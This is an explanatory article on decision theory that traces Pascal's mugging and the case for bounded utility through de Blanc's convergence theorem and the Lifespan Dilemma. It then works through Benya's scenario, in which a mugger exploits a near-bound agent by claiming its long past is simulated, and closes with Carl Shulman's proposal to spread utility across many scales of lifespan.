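# Simulation-based mugging: how the claim that your life is simulated can extract payment from an agent with bounded utility

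## Pascal's mugging and why a bound on utility seems to stop it

Simulation-based mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will result. A stranger tells an agent who has lived for an immense time that this long past is a simulation, that the agent is really far younger, and that paying five dollars will extend its life. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but an agent whose utility function has an upper bound may still find that it ought to pay. The case descends from Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger extracts payment by promising an enormous reward. Bounding utility is a standard answer to that older problem.

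### Expected utility, with and without a ceiling

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, in units called utils. To find a gamble's expected utility, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The agent then picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives an example in money. An agent can bet on a fair coin, gaining 6 dollars on heads and losing 4 on tails. The bet is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × (−4) = 1 dollar on average, and declining is worth nothing, so the agent takes the bet.

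Utility need not rise in proportion to money. Few people would stake their house on a coin flip for the chance of owning two and a half houses, because the second house would matter to them much less than the first. In the theory that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, utilities summarise choices of this kind. If an agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin flip between A and C, then the utility of B is exactly halfway between the utilities of A and C. Utils therefore measure the risks an agent would take, so twice as many happy years need not mean twice as many utils.

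Suppose an agent cares only about how many happy years its life contains. If every year adds one util, its utility function is unbounded, because for any number of utils, some life is worth more. Suppose instead that the first hundred years are worth 50 utils, and that each further century closes half of the remaining gap to 100. Two centuries are then worth 75 utils, three are worth 87.5 and ten about 99.9. A life of t years has utility 100 × (1 − 2^(−t/100)). This function is bounded because no life is worth less than 0 or more than 100 utils, even though a longer life is always better than a shorter one.

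Economists had a reason to bound utility long before Pascal's mugging was described. In the St. Petersburg game, a casino flips a coin until it first comes up tails and pays 2 dollars if that happens on the first flip, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 1 dollar to the average payout (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), and there are infinitely many lengths, so the expected payout is infinite. Yet it would seem absurd to pay millions for one game, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* treats this as at least an apparent counterexample to the rule of maximizing expected value. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) credits Karl Menger with first seeing, in 1934, that a bounded utility function avoids the paradox. If the casino pays in units of utility instead of dollars, the paradox returns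 for any agent whose utility is unbounded.

### The mugger's threat and the mugger's offer

The name "Pascal's mugging" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In it, a mugger threatens to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he gets five dollars. He claims to have powers from "outside the Matrix", meaning a larger world in which ours is a computer simulation. The number 3^^^^3 is finite but far larger than any quantity in physics. Hardly anyone would believe him. But an agent that counts every death equally has to multiply its tiny credence (the probability it gives to his claim) by 3^^^^3, and the resulting expected harm is far greater than any good the five dollars could do elsewhere.

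The problem resembles Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Yudkowsky thought the wager easy to answer, because many possible gods make opposite demands and one can argue that their infinite rewards cancel. Finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. One reader of the post objected that they might well match, since refusing to pay could as easily save the victims as doom them. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. However slight that tendency is, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 gives an enormous result. Yudkowsky did not conclude that one should pay; he wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality. He was worried about an AI that would follow the calculation without questioning it.

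The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the threat into an offer. In his dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet. He offers to bring back double its contents the next day and, when Pascal refuses, ten times its contents. Pascal thinks there is perhaps one chance in a thousand that the mugger would keep such a promise. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal lowers his estimate because he doubts that the man has so much money. So the mugger instead claims to be a magician from the "Seventh Dimension" who can deliver any finite amount of utility.

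Pascal's utility function is unbounded. It increases in proportion to the number of happy days, regardless of when they come. He puts the chance that the mugger has these powers at one in a quadrillion (10^15), and the chance that the mugger both has them and will use them to keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, which the mugger calls 1 util. Pascal would therefore break even in expectation if the mugger promised 10 quadrillion extra days. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 utils in expectation, or 99 after subtracting the 1 util for the wallet, so Pascal hands it over. When Pascal wonders whether he is confused about infinity, the mugger points out that nothing in the offer is infinite.

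Pascal made one avoidable mistake. He had been lowering his credence as the offers rose, but then he agreed to a single probability for every promise the mugger might make, before hearing it. Yudkowsky later pointed out in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that Bostrom's number is too small to cause trouble without that concession. The mugger offers 10^18 days, and Yudkowsky was quite willing to give a random stranger's claim to such powers less than one chance in 10^18. The argument needs promises that grow faster than any reasonable credence can fall.

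### Promises that grow faster than their probability shrinks

The Solomonoff prior is one formal account of how fast a credence should fall. It assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in, treating each hypothesis as a computer program that would produce what the agent observes. A hypothesis whose shortest program is n bits long gets a probability of roughly 2^(−n), so simpler hypotheses start out more probable, as Occam's razor recommends. An extra 20 bits makes a hypothesis about a million times less probable.

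The length of a program, however, has little to do with the size of the world it describes. A short program can run for a very long time and fill an enormous memory. Suppose the mugger promises to save a googol (10^100) lives. A program that specified his home universe, his powers and his motives would surely need more than 332 bits, so its probability would be less than 2^(−332), or about 10^(−100), which is small enough to cancel the promise. Now suppose he promises to save a googolplex lives, which is 10 to the power of a googol. To cancel that promise, the program would have to be about a googol bits long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a googolplex can be written briefly as 10^(10^100), so specifying it adds very few bits to the program.

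Larger numbers are almost as cheap. Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, which people often type with the sign ^, builds each operation by repeating the one before:

- 3^3 is ordinary exponentiation, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3^^3 is repeated exponentiation, 3^(3^3) = 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it.

A fourth arrow repeats the third operation, which gives Yudkowsky's 3^^^^3 and the still larger 4^^^^4. TREE(100), which comes from the mathematical study of branching diagrams, is vastly larger again. For the muggings, it matters only that these numbers are finite, that each is far larger than the ones before it, and that a short text can define them.

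A draft note called *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* puts the argument in a few symbols. Imagine a program that contains, ready-made, everything the agent has observed so far, and then goes on to create m^^^m long and happy lives. Everything in the program except the choice of m takes some fixed number of bits, C. Specifying m takes about log₂ m more. The prior probability of the hypothesis is therefore about 2^(−C)/m. If each life is worth one util, the hypothesis adds

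2^(−C) × (m^^^m) / m

to the expected utility. Going from m = 10 to m = 20 halves the probability, while the number of lives rises from 10^^^10 to 20^^^20. C may be huge, but it stays the same, and at some m the growth overwhelms it. From there on, each larger m adds more to the total than the last. No mugger has to appear for this to matter, since the agent can think of such hypotheses unaided.

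### De Blanc's theorem

The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved a general version in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). In his model, an agent faces an environment that returns a number for each input, and the agent's utility depends on that number. The agent gives some positive probability to every computable environment that fits its observations so far. (A function is computable if some program can calculate it.) These probabilities may fall quickly along the list of programs, but they must stay above some positive computable function. Utility must be unbounded, and its absolute value must stay above some unbounded computable function. Under these conditions, the expected utility of every input is undefined.

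The proof uses a quantity B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs would return on a given input. B(n) exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many n. De Blanc constructs environments that agree with everything the agent has observed and have a utility of at least B(n) in absolute value. The condition on the prior keeps 1 divided by the probability of such an environment below a computable function. So for infinitely many of these environments, the absolute utility is larger than 1 divided by the probability, and utility times probability is at least 1 in absolute value. The sum for expected utility therefore has infinitely many terms of at least that size and does not converge.

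A bounded utility function avoids this problem, because if every utility lies between 0 and 100, so does every probability-weighted average of them. De Blanc concluded that the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly and has to compare whole policies. If utility is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined; if it is unbounded only upwards, the expected utility is either undefined or infinite. Either way, the agent cannot use expected utility to prefer one policy to another, which is a worse problem than losing five dollars to a stranger.

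De Blanc acknowledged the second paper's weakest premise, that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, as if a person cared about the perception of their family and not about the family. An agent with other concerns may escape the theorem, though *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* reaches the same conclusion without that premise, by counting lives instead of perceptions. De Blanc also listed other ways to avoid the conclusion, including using a utility function that no program can compute and excluding some computable environments from consideration. He thought that a bounded utility function might be the simplest remedy.

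The philosopher Vann McGee gave a different argument for a bound in 1999, which *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (2025) recounts. A bookmaker can offer an agent with unbounded utility an infinite series of bets, each with an expected gain of one util, that together are certain to lose. The post concedes that the argument is limited because nobody can place infinitely many bets. A commenter made the sharper objection that the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − … grows towards plus infinity or minus infinity depending on how one brackets the terms, yet no mathematician infers from this that there is a largest integer. On this view, McGee's result comes from how infinite sums behave, not from the utility function. The objection carries less weight against Pascal's mugging, where a single finite offer is enough.

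### The Lifespan Dilemma

A second argument for bounding utility involves no possible liar and needs no theory of priors. Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma*, which develops an argument by Wei Dai, starts with an agent that has a 20% chance of dying within the hour and an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years. For a penny, a completely trustworthy being will lengthen the life to 10^(10^(10^10)) years but multiply the chance of survival by 0.999999, which reduces it to 79.99992%. This looks like an excellent bargain even if utility grows only with the logarithm of lifespan, because the utility of surviving rises from 10^10 to 10^(10^10) while the chance of surviving falls by a millionth of its value.

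Then the same offer comes again, without the penny. After about 2.3 billion trades that each looked like an improvement, the agent has one chance in 10^1000 of an unimaginably long life and will otherwise die within the hour. Most people would much rather have the gamble they started with. But if utility is an unbounded function of lifespan, some sequence of longer and longer lives justifies every trade. In *Lifespan Dilemma*, steven0461 and Yudkowsky conclude that anyone who rejects the outcome must seemingly either stop maximizing expected utility or adopt a bounded utility function. The economist Robert Aumann had already made much the same case for a bound. According to *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, he argued that without one, however small the chance of winning a lottery, some prize would make it preferable to a long and happy life.

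If utility is capped at 100 utils and death within the hour counts as 0, the agent stops accepting trades early. If the original lifespan is worth 90 utils, the first gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 90 = 72. The agent accepts only trades that raise its expected utility, and even the longest life is worth no more than 100 utils, so its chance of survival can never fall below 72%. Once the life on offer is worth 99.9999 utils, a longer life cannot make up for losing another millionth of the current chance of survival.

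Bounding utility has its own drawback. Beckstead and Thomas (2021), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of uncertain prospects must have one of three unwelcome features. It may be reckless, recommending that an agent give up any sure payoff for a tiny chance of a large enough one. It may be timid, sometimes recommending that an agent pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may deny that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. An agent with the ceiling just described is timid. At 99.9999 utils, it refuses any further extension of its life, however long, if accepting would reduce its chance of survival by one millionth.

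### What the ceiling does to the mugger's offer

Consider again the agent for whom a hundred happy years are worth 50 utils and no life is worth more than 100. It expects to live those hundred years, and five dollars are worth 0.000001 util to it. A mugger offers more years in return for the five dollars. At the very best, his promise would raise the agent's utility from 50 to just under 100. If the agent's credence in the promise is p, paying gains it at most 50 × p utils in expectation, and it should refuse whenever

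50 × p < 0.000001, that is, p < 0.00000002.

The agent rejects any promise to which it assigns a probability below 1 in 50 million, whether the mugger offers a googolplex of years or 4^^^^4. Bostrom's Pascal assigns the mugger's promise a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion. At that probability, even the best possible promise is worth one 200-millionth as much as the five dollars.

The floor protects against threats in the same way. This agent can lose at most the 50 utils it has, so a threat's probability must also exceed 2 in 100 million before averting it is worth five dollars. The limits must cover everything the agent cares about. A reader quoted in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* pointed out that capping the value of adding more people would not be enough, because a mugger could still promise to create one person and give her any number of utils.

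In general, the threshold probability is the utility the agent would lose by paying, divided by the most it could gain. Conversely, if an agent would refuse to give up 0.000001 util for any promise it believes with probability 2 in 100 million, however large the promise, then no promise can be worth more than about 50 utils to it. Anyone who maximizes expected utility and would refuse such muggers whatever they promised therefore already has a bound on how much utility they could gain.

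The bounded agent gives each probability its full weight and limits only the utilities. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a friend who instead treats every chance of 1 in 20 or less as zero. He will bet on a twenty-sided die, winning a penny on any number up to 19 and owing a ruinous sum on a 20, so he will soon lose everything he owns. The bounded agent would decline that bet, since a 1-in-20 chance of ruin lowers its expected utility far more than a penny raises it. But because it doesn't ignore small probabilities, a mugger with a somewhat better story can still succeed. If the agent's credence in a vastly longer life were one in a million, the promise would be worth up to 0.00005 util, fifty times the utility it would lose by paying, and the agent would pay.

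## The mugger who says your long life is simulated

A bounded agent refuses a mugger only while its credence in his promise stays below a threshold, which was 1 in 50 million for the agent that expected to live a hundred years. The threshold depends on how much utility the agent would lose by paying and how much it could gain, both of which vary with its situation. An agent that has lived an immensely long life lacks almost nothing that five dollars can buy. If a mugger can keep the possible gain large while the loss from paying shrinks, he can get the money with a far less credible story.

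Benya, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, described a mugger of this kind in a post that follows up Yudkowsky's original mugging and *The Lifespan Dilemma*. The post is dated 6 December 2012 in LessWrong's index of posts on *Pascal's Mugging*.

### An offer to a very old agent

Benya's agent values years of fun, and its utility function has a ceiling of 100 utils. Five points fix the scale:

- Any "positive singularity", meaning a future in which the arrival of superhuman AI turns out well, is worth at least 50 utils.
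- A billion years of fun are worth 80 utils.
- A googol years are worth 99 utils.
- A googolplex years are worth 99.9 utils.
- 4^^^^4 years are worth 100 − ε utils, where ε (epsilon) is some tiny positive amount.

Extending a life from a billion years to a googol years makes it 10^91 times longer and adds 19 utils. Extending it from a googolplex years to 4^^^^4 years adds less than 0.1 util, even though it makes the life longer by a factor too large to write out in digits.

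Now suppose the universe turns out to support TREE(100) years of fun, and the agent has already lived 4^^^^4 of them. The AI that once looked after humanity has shut itself down because nobody needs it any more. A stranger tells the agent that it is really only a billion years old and is living in a very convincing simulation. For five dollars, he says, he will use his powers from outside the simulation to extend the agent's life to a googol years.

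The mugger is lying, but if his story were true, paying him the five dollars would raise the agent's utility from 80 to 99. No other choice has changed the agent's utility by as much as 19 utils in a very long time.

The figure of 19 utils depends on two details that the mugger leaves unstated. First, the long past must be a false memory. If the agent had really enjoyed 4^^^^4 years inside a simulation, its utility would still be near the bound, unless it cares where its fun takes place. Second, the agent's real life must be due to end at about a billion years. If it could expect to reach a googol years anyway, the mugger's offer would gain it nothing.

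Benya later added that 4^^^^4 stands for any lifespan long enough to bring the agent within ε of the ceiling. How long that is depends on the utility function. If each further century closes half of the remaining gap to 100, as in the earlier example, a life of about 10,600 years comes within 10^(−30) util of the ceiling. Benya noted that one could also choose a function that comes that close only for infinite lifespans whose definitions are too complicated for a human mind to grasp.

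### When the agent should pay

Benya gave no formula, but the figures in the post are enough to derive one. The calculation below uses those figures and some others chosen for illustration.

The agent does not know which of two lives it has had. When a reader returned to the case in 2021 and asked how anyone could apply a bounded utility function without knowing how close to the bound they were, another replied that this is ordinary uncertainty about facts. The agent knows how many utils each life is worth. It only has to weigh the two possibilities by their probabilities, for which it needs five quantities:

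- p is its credence that the past is simulated and that it is really a billion years old.
- q1 is the chance, if that is so, that it gets the extension after paying.
- q0 is the chance, if that is so, that it gets the extension after refusing.
- c′ is the utility that giving up five dollars costs it if the past is simulated.
- c is the utility that giving up five dollars costs it if the past is real.

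If the past is simulated, paying raises the chance of the extension from q0 to q1. The extension is worth 19 utils, so this is worth (q1 − q0) × 19 utils, less the cost c′. If the past is real, paying costs c and brings nothing. The agent should therefore pay when

p(q1 − q0) × 19 − pc′ > (1 − p)c.

If the past is real and paying only means somewhat less fun in the future, the cost c is at most ε. The agent has already had its 4^^^^4 years and nobody can take them away, so it will end up with at least 100 − ε utils if it pays and less than 100 if it refuses. The cost is probably much less than ε, because the agent gives up five dollars and not its entire future.

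Suppose c is 10^(−30) util, c′ is zero, and the extension is certain if the agent pays and impossible if it refuses, so q1 − q0 = 1. The agent then pays if its credence is above about 5 × 10^(−32), which is roughly the probability that a fair coin lands heads 104 times in a row.

The agent may lose more than future fun by paying. People dislike being cheated and might mind it even after a very long and happy life. This loss can be larger than ε because it lowers the utility the agent already has. If being swindled out of five dollars lowers utility by 0.001 util, the agent should pay only if the credence exceeds about 5 × 10^(−5), or 1 in 19,000, so it can refuse most strangers. The table shows how the threshold changes with c and with the difference that paying makes, with c′ held at zero.

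| Cost of paying if the past is real (c) | Difference paying makes to the chance of an extension (q1 − q0) | Credence above which the agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−30) util | 1 | 5 × 10^(−32) |
| 10^(−30) util | 1 in a million | 5 × 10^(−26) |
| 0.000001 util | 1 | 5 × 10^(−8) |
| 0.001 util | 1 | 5 × 10^(−5) |
| 0.001 util | 1 in a million | 98% |

Setting c′ to zero is reasonable if simulated dollars are worth nothing to the real agent, but less so if the agent could use them to escape the simulation in some other way. Suppose it has its own scheme that costs five dollars and, if the past is simulated, has one chance in a million of bringing the same extension. Giving up that scheme loses 19 × 0.000001 = 0.000019 util, so c′ is 0.000019. The mugger is then worth paying only if he improves the agent's chances by more than one in a million. This holds for any value of p, so even an agent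 certain that its past was simulated would refuse a less useful mugger. It would spend the money on its own scheme rather than on ordinary pleasures, and perhaps the rest of its budget as well.

### A moderate reward and a minute cost

Against an unbounded agent, the ordinary mugger wins by making promises that grow faster than their probability shrinks. Benya's mugger would gain little from this method because his target's utility is bounded. He offers a googol years, and raising the offer to the vastly larger 4^^^^4 years would increase the stake only from 19 utils to just under 20. Even if he told the agent that it had come into existence a moment ago and could have 4^^^^4 years, the stake would be at most 100 utils, which would lower the threshold by a factor of about five. He would gain more by making his story more believable. A story that offers half as many utils but is ten times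 as believable is worth five times as much to the agent.

The mugger succeeds because paying costs the agent so little. Bostrom's Pascal gave his mugger's promise a credence of 1 in 10 quadrillion. At that credence, the bounded agent that expected to live a hundred years would refuse any promise. For the agent near the bound, the extension is worth 19 × 10^(−16) util in expectation. If the cost of paying, c, is 10^(−30) util, the expected gain is almost two quadrillion times the cost.

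Old age alone does not make an agent easier to mug in this way. Under the function on which each century closes half of the remaining gap, if five dollars are worth 0.000001 util to an agent that expects to live a hundred years, they are worth 91 extra seconds of life to it. Suppose that they also buy 91 seconds for an agent whose life will last ten thousand years. Those seconds are worth about 1.6 × 10^(−36) util to the older agent, but the most it could gain from living longer has shrunk by the same factor, to about 8 × 10^(−29) util. If a mugger accepts that the older agent's past is real and offers only more years, both agents refuse him at any credence below 1 in 50 million.

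Suppose the mugger tells the older agent that it will really die at a hundred, and that five dollars will buy it another century. That century would raise its utility from 50 to 75. If he is lying, losing five dollars lowers its utility by only 1.6 × 10^(−36) util. With c′ at zero and payment certain to work, the threshold falls from 1 in 50 million to about 6 × 10^(−38). It falls this far because the agent stands to gain as much as a short-lived agent if the story is true, but loses as little as a long-lived one if it is false. On other bounded functions, the threshold for an ordinary offer may rise or fall with age, because the value of five dollars and the value of everything still to come need not shrink in proportion.

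If the agent's utility depends only on its years of fun and its past is real, a threat to kill it can take away no more than ε. But if suffering also counts, a mugger can threaten to torture it for so long that its utility would fall from almost 100 to 50. He doesn't need to claim that its past is simulated. The agent would lose 50 utils if he carried out the threat, while giving up five dollars would lower its utility by only c. If c is 10^(−30) util and paying is certain to prevent the torture, a credence in the threat above 2 × 10^(−32) is enough to make the agent pay.

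The reader who raised the case again in 2021 worried about this kind of threat to someone near the upper bound. The reply was that refusing is always justified at some low enough credence, because money always has some value and the threatened harm is limited, but that how low depends on how good things already are. That is true, but an agent whose threshold is 2 × 10^(−32) may still end up paying a liar, because the bound only keeps the threshold above zero and the agent's credence in the lie may be higher than the threshold.

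### Acting on a story one does not believe

At a credence of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the agent is about as sure as anyone could be that the mugger is lying, yet it acts exactly as it would if it were certain he was telling the truth. This is consistent, because in an expected utility calculation a hypothesis's influence on the choice depends on its probability multiplied by its stake. The stake is the difference in utility that the choice can make if the hypothesis is true. The simulated past, with a probability of 10^(−16) and a stake of 19 utils, therefore has more influence than the real past, which has nearly all the probability but a stake of 10^(−30) util.

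Offering the agent bets for money would not reveal its beliefs. Suppose a bookmaker will pay it a million dollars if its past is real and take five dollars from it if its past is simulated. Anyone practically certain that their past was real would normally accept. But if the agent's past is real, a million dollars adds less than ε to its utility. Let ε be 10^(−30), let the probability that the past is simulated be 10^(−16), and let five dollars be worth 0.000001 util to a billion-year-old. The expected loss is then 10^(−16) × 0.000001 = 10^(−22) util, at least a hundred million times the possible gain. The agent therefore declines, and an observer would think it believed the mugger.

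The same imbalance appears with ordinary probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone for whom 10^10 extra years of happy life come extremely close to the upper limit of value. This person can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads, but an hour and one second of misery on tails. A bounded theory can favour the first toss, because near the limit the additional years can be worth less than avoiding one second of misery. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the larger difference in value, which is on tails, determines the choice. In Benya's case, the outcome with the larger stake is extremely improbable, but it still determines the choice because the other stake is smaller by an even greater factor.

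An improbable story can have this effect without a mugger. In Beckstead and Thomas's case "Lingering doubt", everyone in Utopia has an extremely good life, and historians have reasonably good evidence that people in the past did too. But they cannot quite rule out a conspiracy theory that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a past as bad as our own. The inhabitants can choose between two policies. One would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are accurate. The other would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

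If value has an upper limit, the second policy may be better. Suppose that the world is within 10^(−12) util of the limit if the records are accurate. Benefiting everyone then adds less than 10^(−12) util. If the records are false and the world is only middling, helping a few people might add 0.001 util. The second policy is then better if your credence in the conspiracy is above about one in a billion.

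Beckstead and Thomas count this against bounded value. They think a modest benefit to everyone alive matters a good deal, even if small doubts about history remain. They also argue that the case weakens a main attraction of a bound, because an agent that adopts one to avoid long shots will still take some. One reader of their paper found this kind of long shot much easier to accept than Pascal's mugging. Creating value where there is still room for it seemed reasonable to that reader, even if it is much less efficient.

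The reader's defence fits Utopia better than it fits the mugging. The conspiracy theory concerns ordinary human dishonesty, which has many historical examples, and nobody in Utopia gains by telling the story. The mugger asks the agent to believe in a hidden world and in his power over it, and he profits if it does. These differences affect how probable the two stories are, but they don't change the calculation itself. With a stake of 19 utils against 10^(−30), a story can become much less credible before the agent stops paying.

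### Does paying mean giving up the long life?

Benya's post ends by claiming that an agent whose utility really is bounded must endorse paying, and must accept that it will therefore miss out on 4^^^^4 years of fun, even in a universe with room for TREE(100). But a single payment of five dollars does not deprive the agent of 4^^^^4 years it would otherwise have had. If the past is real, the agent has already had those years, and it loses five dollars by paying. If the past is simulated, the agent has not had those years and was not going to have them. Paying then gives it the chance of a googol years, which is far fewer than 4^^^^4 but far more than a billion.

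The remark makes more sense as a description of an agent that always reasons this way. Long before it had lived 4^^^^4 years, such an agent would get so close to the bound that improbable stories would outweigh its remaining fun, and it might spend on them everything it needed to keep enjoying itself. The case for a single five-dollar payment does not depend on this much larger sacrifice, which would require many payments or a very high price.

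### What has to be true for the agent to pay

The agent must be near the bound, since otherwise c need not be tiny. If 4^^^^4 years of fun were worth only 60 utils, the agent could still gain 40 more and might have as much use for five dollars as a young person has. Carl Shulman, replying to Benya, suggested spreading utility over ever longer lifespans so that much would remain at stake.

The years already lived must count towards the agent's utility, as they do if it has lifetime utility, which depends on its whole life. With future-only utility, which counts only what happens from now on, the past 4^^^^4 years would use up none of the 100 utils. Five dollars could then matter as much to the agent as when it was young, and the mugger would face an ordinary bounded agent.

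The agent's credence in the story must not be too small relative to c. Neither a low credence nor a small c is enough on its own to decide whether the agent should pay. When payment is certain to work and c′ is zero, a credence of 10^(−40) is too low if losing five dollars lowers the agent's utility by 10^(−30) util, but more than high enough if the loss lowers it by 10^(−50).

Finally, paying must raise the chance that the agent's life is extended. The agent could be quite certain that its past was simulated and still have no reason to pay. The mugger might be an ordinary inhabitant of the simulation who has guessed that it is one but has no power to extend the agent's life, in which case q1 and q0 are both zero. He might be a benefactor who will extend the agent's life whatever it does, so that both are one. Or he might be testing the agent and extend its life only if it refuses, which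 makes q1 − q0 negative and paying a mistake.

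## Can the utility function be reshaped so that much is always at stake?

Benya's agent is near the bound only because its utility function assigns almost 100 utils to 4^^^^4 years of life. A bounded utility function can approach its bound as slowly as one likes, so an agent that old could still have much to gain. The mugger would then have to compete with anything else that might help the agent gain it.

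### Weight on many scales of life

Carl Shulman made this objection in the comments on Benya's post. He pointed out that the mugging requires a utility function that gives no significant weight to living TREE(100) years or forever. He preferred to spread utility over every scale of life he could think of. His list began with a happy human lifespan, thousands of years of moderately enhanced life, and billions of years on a limited energy budget. It continued with life as a "Jupiter-brain" (a computer the size of a planet), then lifespans on the scale of the number of atoms in the universe or of the enormous finite numbers that mathematicians can define. It ended with finite numbers of years that only a far larger brain could represent, and then infinite life.

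The same method answers a familiar objection to bounded utility. Critics look for a gain that a bounded agent would ignore even though it seems worth a modest effort. The utility function can include a separate term for any such gain, as long as the sum of all the terms is finite.

An example with ten scales shows how this affects the mugger. A life gains 10 utils as it reaches each scale, and the ten lives in this table are illustrative.

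| A life that lasts | Total utility |
|---|---|
| A happy human lifespan | 10 |
| Thousands of years | 20 |
| A billion years | 30 |
| A googol years | 40 |
| A googolplex years | 50 |
| 3^^^3 years | 60 |
| 4^^^^4 years | 70 |
| TREE(100) years | 80 |
| A finite number of years that only a vast mind could define | 90 |
| Forever | 100 |

An agent that has lived 4^^^^4 years has 70 utils. Benya's universe can support TREE(100) years, so it is physically possible for the agent to gain another 10 utils. Suppose that spending five dollars on the agent's safety would raise its chance of living long enough to gain them by one in a billion. Paying a liar then lowers its expected utility by 10 × 10^(−9) = 10^(−8) util. If the mugger is telling the truth, his extension from a billion years to a googol is worth 40 − 30 = 10 utils. Assuming that payment is certain to work and simulated dollars are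 worthless, the agent meets the payment condition only if its credence in the story is above about one in a billion. On Benya's function, where paying a liar loses 10^(−30) util, a credence of 5 × 10^(−32) was enough, so the story now has to be about 2 × 10^22 times as credible.

The claim that the past is simulated also loses most of its advantage. Suppose the mugger offers eternal life. The offer is worth 70 utils if he says that the agent is really a billion years old, and 30 if he concedes that its past is real, so lying makes the offer only 2.3 times as valuable. On Benya's function, an agent with a real past could gain less than ε from any offer, so the mugging depended on the lie.

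### What five dollars can still buy

Having 30 utils left to gain does not by itself protect the agent. The payment condition depends on how much utility the agent loses by giving up five dollars, which depends on what the money could have bought. The remaining utils all require enormous jumps in lifespan, and a pleasant afternoon brings a life of 4^^^^4 years no closer to TREE(100). If the money could only have bought such an afternoon, the agent loses almost nothing by paying. In the example, the agent was protected only because the five dollars improved its chance of such a jump by one in a billion. Call that improvement r. The jump and the mugger's extension are each worth 10 utils, so the agent pays whenever its credence in the mugger is greater than r.

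If the universe could support only slightly more than 4^^^^4 years, r would be the probability of something outlandish, such as finding a loophole in the laws of physics. With r at 10^(−40), an agent that thought the mugger had one chance in 10 quadrillion of telling the truth would pay him. An agent that refused would do so because it had a better long shot to spend the money on. Benya's post opens with the joke that an AI with unbounded utility need not fear muggers, because it can always think of a harebrained scheme with better odds than theirs. Spreading the weights protects a bounded agent in much the same way when the known universe has little more to offer.

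### The shrinking remainder

Ten scales eventually run out. One might hope to avoid this by having infinitely many finite scales, each far longer than the one before. They cannot all be worth 10 utils, or any other fixed amount, because the total would be infinite. Let the n-th scale be worth w_n utils, where every w_n is positive and together they add up to 100. An agent that has reached the n-th scale still has a remainder of

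R_n = 100 − (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n).

Since the weights add up to 100, the sum in brackets approaches 100 and R_n approaches zero. So for any ε > 0, there is some scale at which the agent has less than ε left to gain.

How soon that happens depends on the weights. If they are 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, the remainder after n scales is 100/2^n, which is 0.78 util after seven scales and falls below 10^(−30) util at the 107th. If the n-th scale is instead worth 100/(n(n + 1)) utils, the weights begin 50, 16.7, 8.3, 5, and the remainder is 100/(n + 1). The remainder is then 12.5 utils after seven scales and takes about 10^32 scales to fall below 10^(−30). The delay is immense, since each scale could exceed the previous one by as much as TREE(100) exceeds 4^^^^4, but the mugger can simply wait until the agent has almost 100 utils, as one commenter told Shulman.

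*Ethics Needs A Marginal Revolution* uses the same arithmetic to object to any cap on well-being. However small an amount of value we pick, someone who has already lived long enough would gain less than that from another thousand years, each as good as a year can be. The post gives the example of a life of a googolplex years and calls the result very implausible. Shulman's spread does little to answer this objection. On the ten-scale function, a person who has lived a googolplex years still has 50 utils left to gain, but a thousand more years would add almost none of them.

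An agent with bounded utility can always have much to gain if it gives infinite life a weight of its own. Suppose that finite lives approach 80 utils as they get longer and that living forever is worth 100. Then the agent always has at least 20 utils left to gain, however many years it has lived. Shulman treated infinite life separately because it never ends, whereas he saw limits to what a longer finite life could add. Very early in a life of 4^^^^4 years, even a planet-sized brain would have been in every state it can be in, and from then on it could only repeat itself or grow. He was not much more attracted to blissful repetition at the size of a galaxy than at the size of a planet. Another commenter suggested that dying may be bad however late it comes, so that every finite life includes a loss that an endless life avoids.

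With such a function, the agent stays away from the bound until it is sure of living forever. But extra finite years eventually become worth almost nothing compared with those 20 utils, and the agent will then devote all its resources to any chance of infinite life. A mugger can offer such a chance too, and the agent will pay him the five dollars unless it knows a better way to pursue infinite life.

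### How many scales can a mind describe?

Shulman thought that a finite number of scales would be enough. A human brain can represent only a limited number of simple concepts, so a person can spread their utility across enough scales to capture any easy gain that would look noticeably different to a human. Another commenter doubted that there were even as many scales as Shulman had listed. This commenter found the numbers that mathematicians can already define so far beyond imagination that larger computable ones hardly seemed different, though numbers that no program can compute would be a further large step.

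In a later clarification, Benya partly concedes this reply by allowing for utility functions that come within ε of the bound only for infinite lifespans with incomprehensibly long definitions. No finite past could bring an agent with such a function near the bound. The mugger would then have to rely on five dollars being useless for reaching the higher scales.

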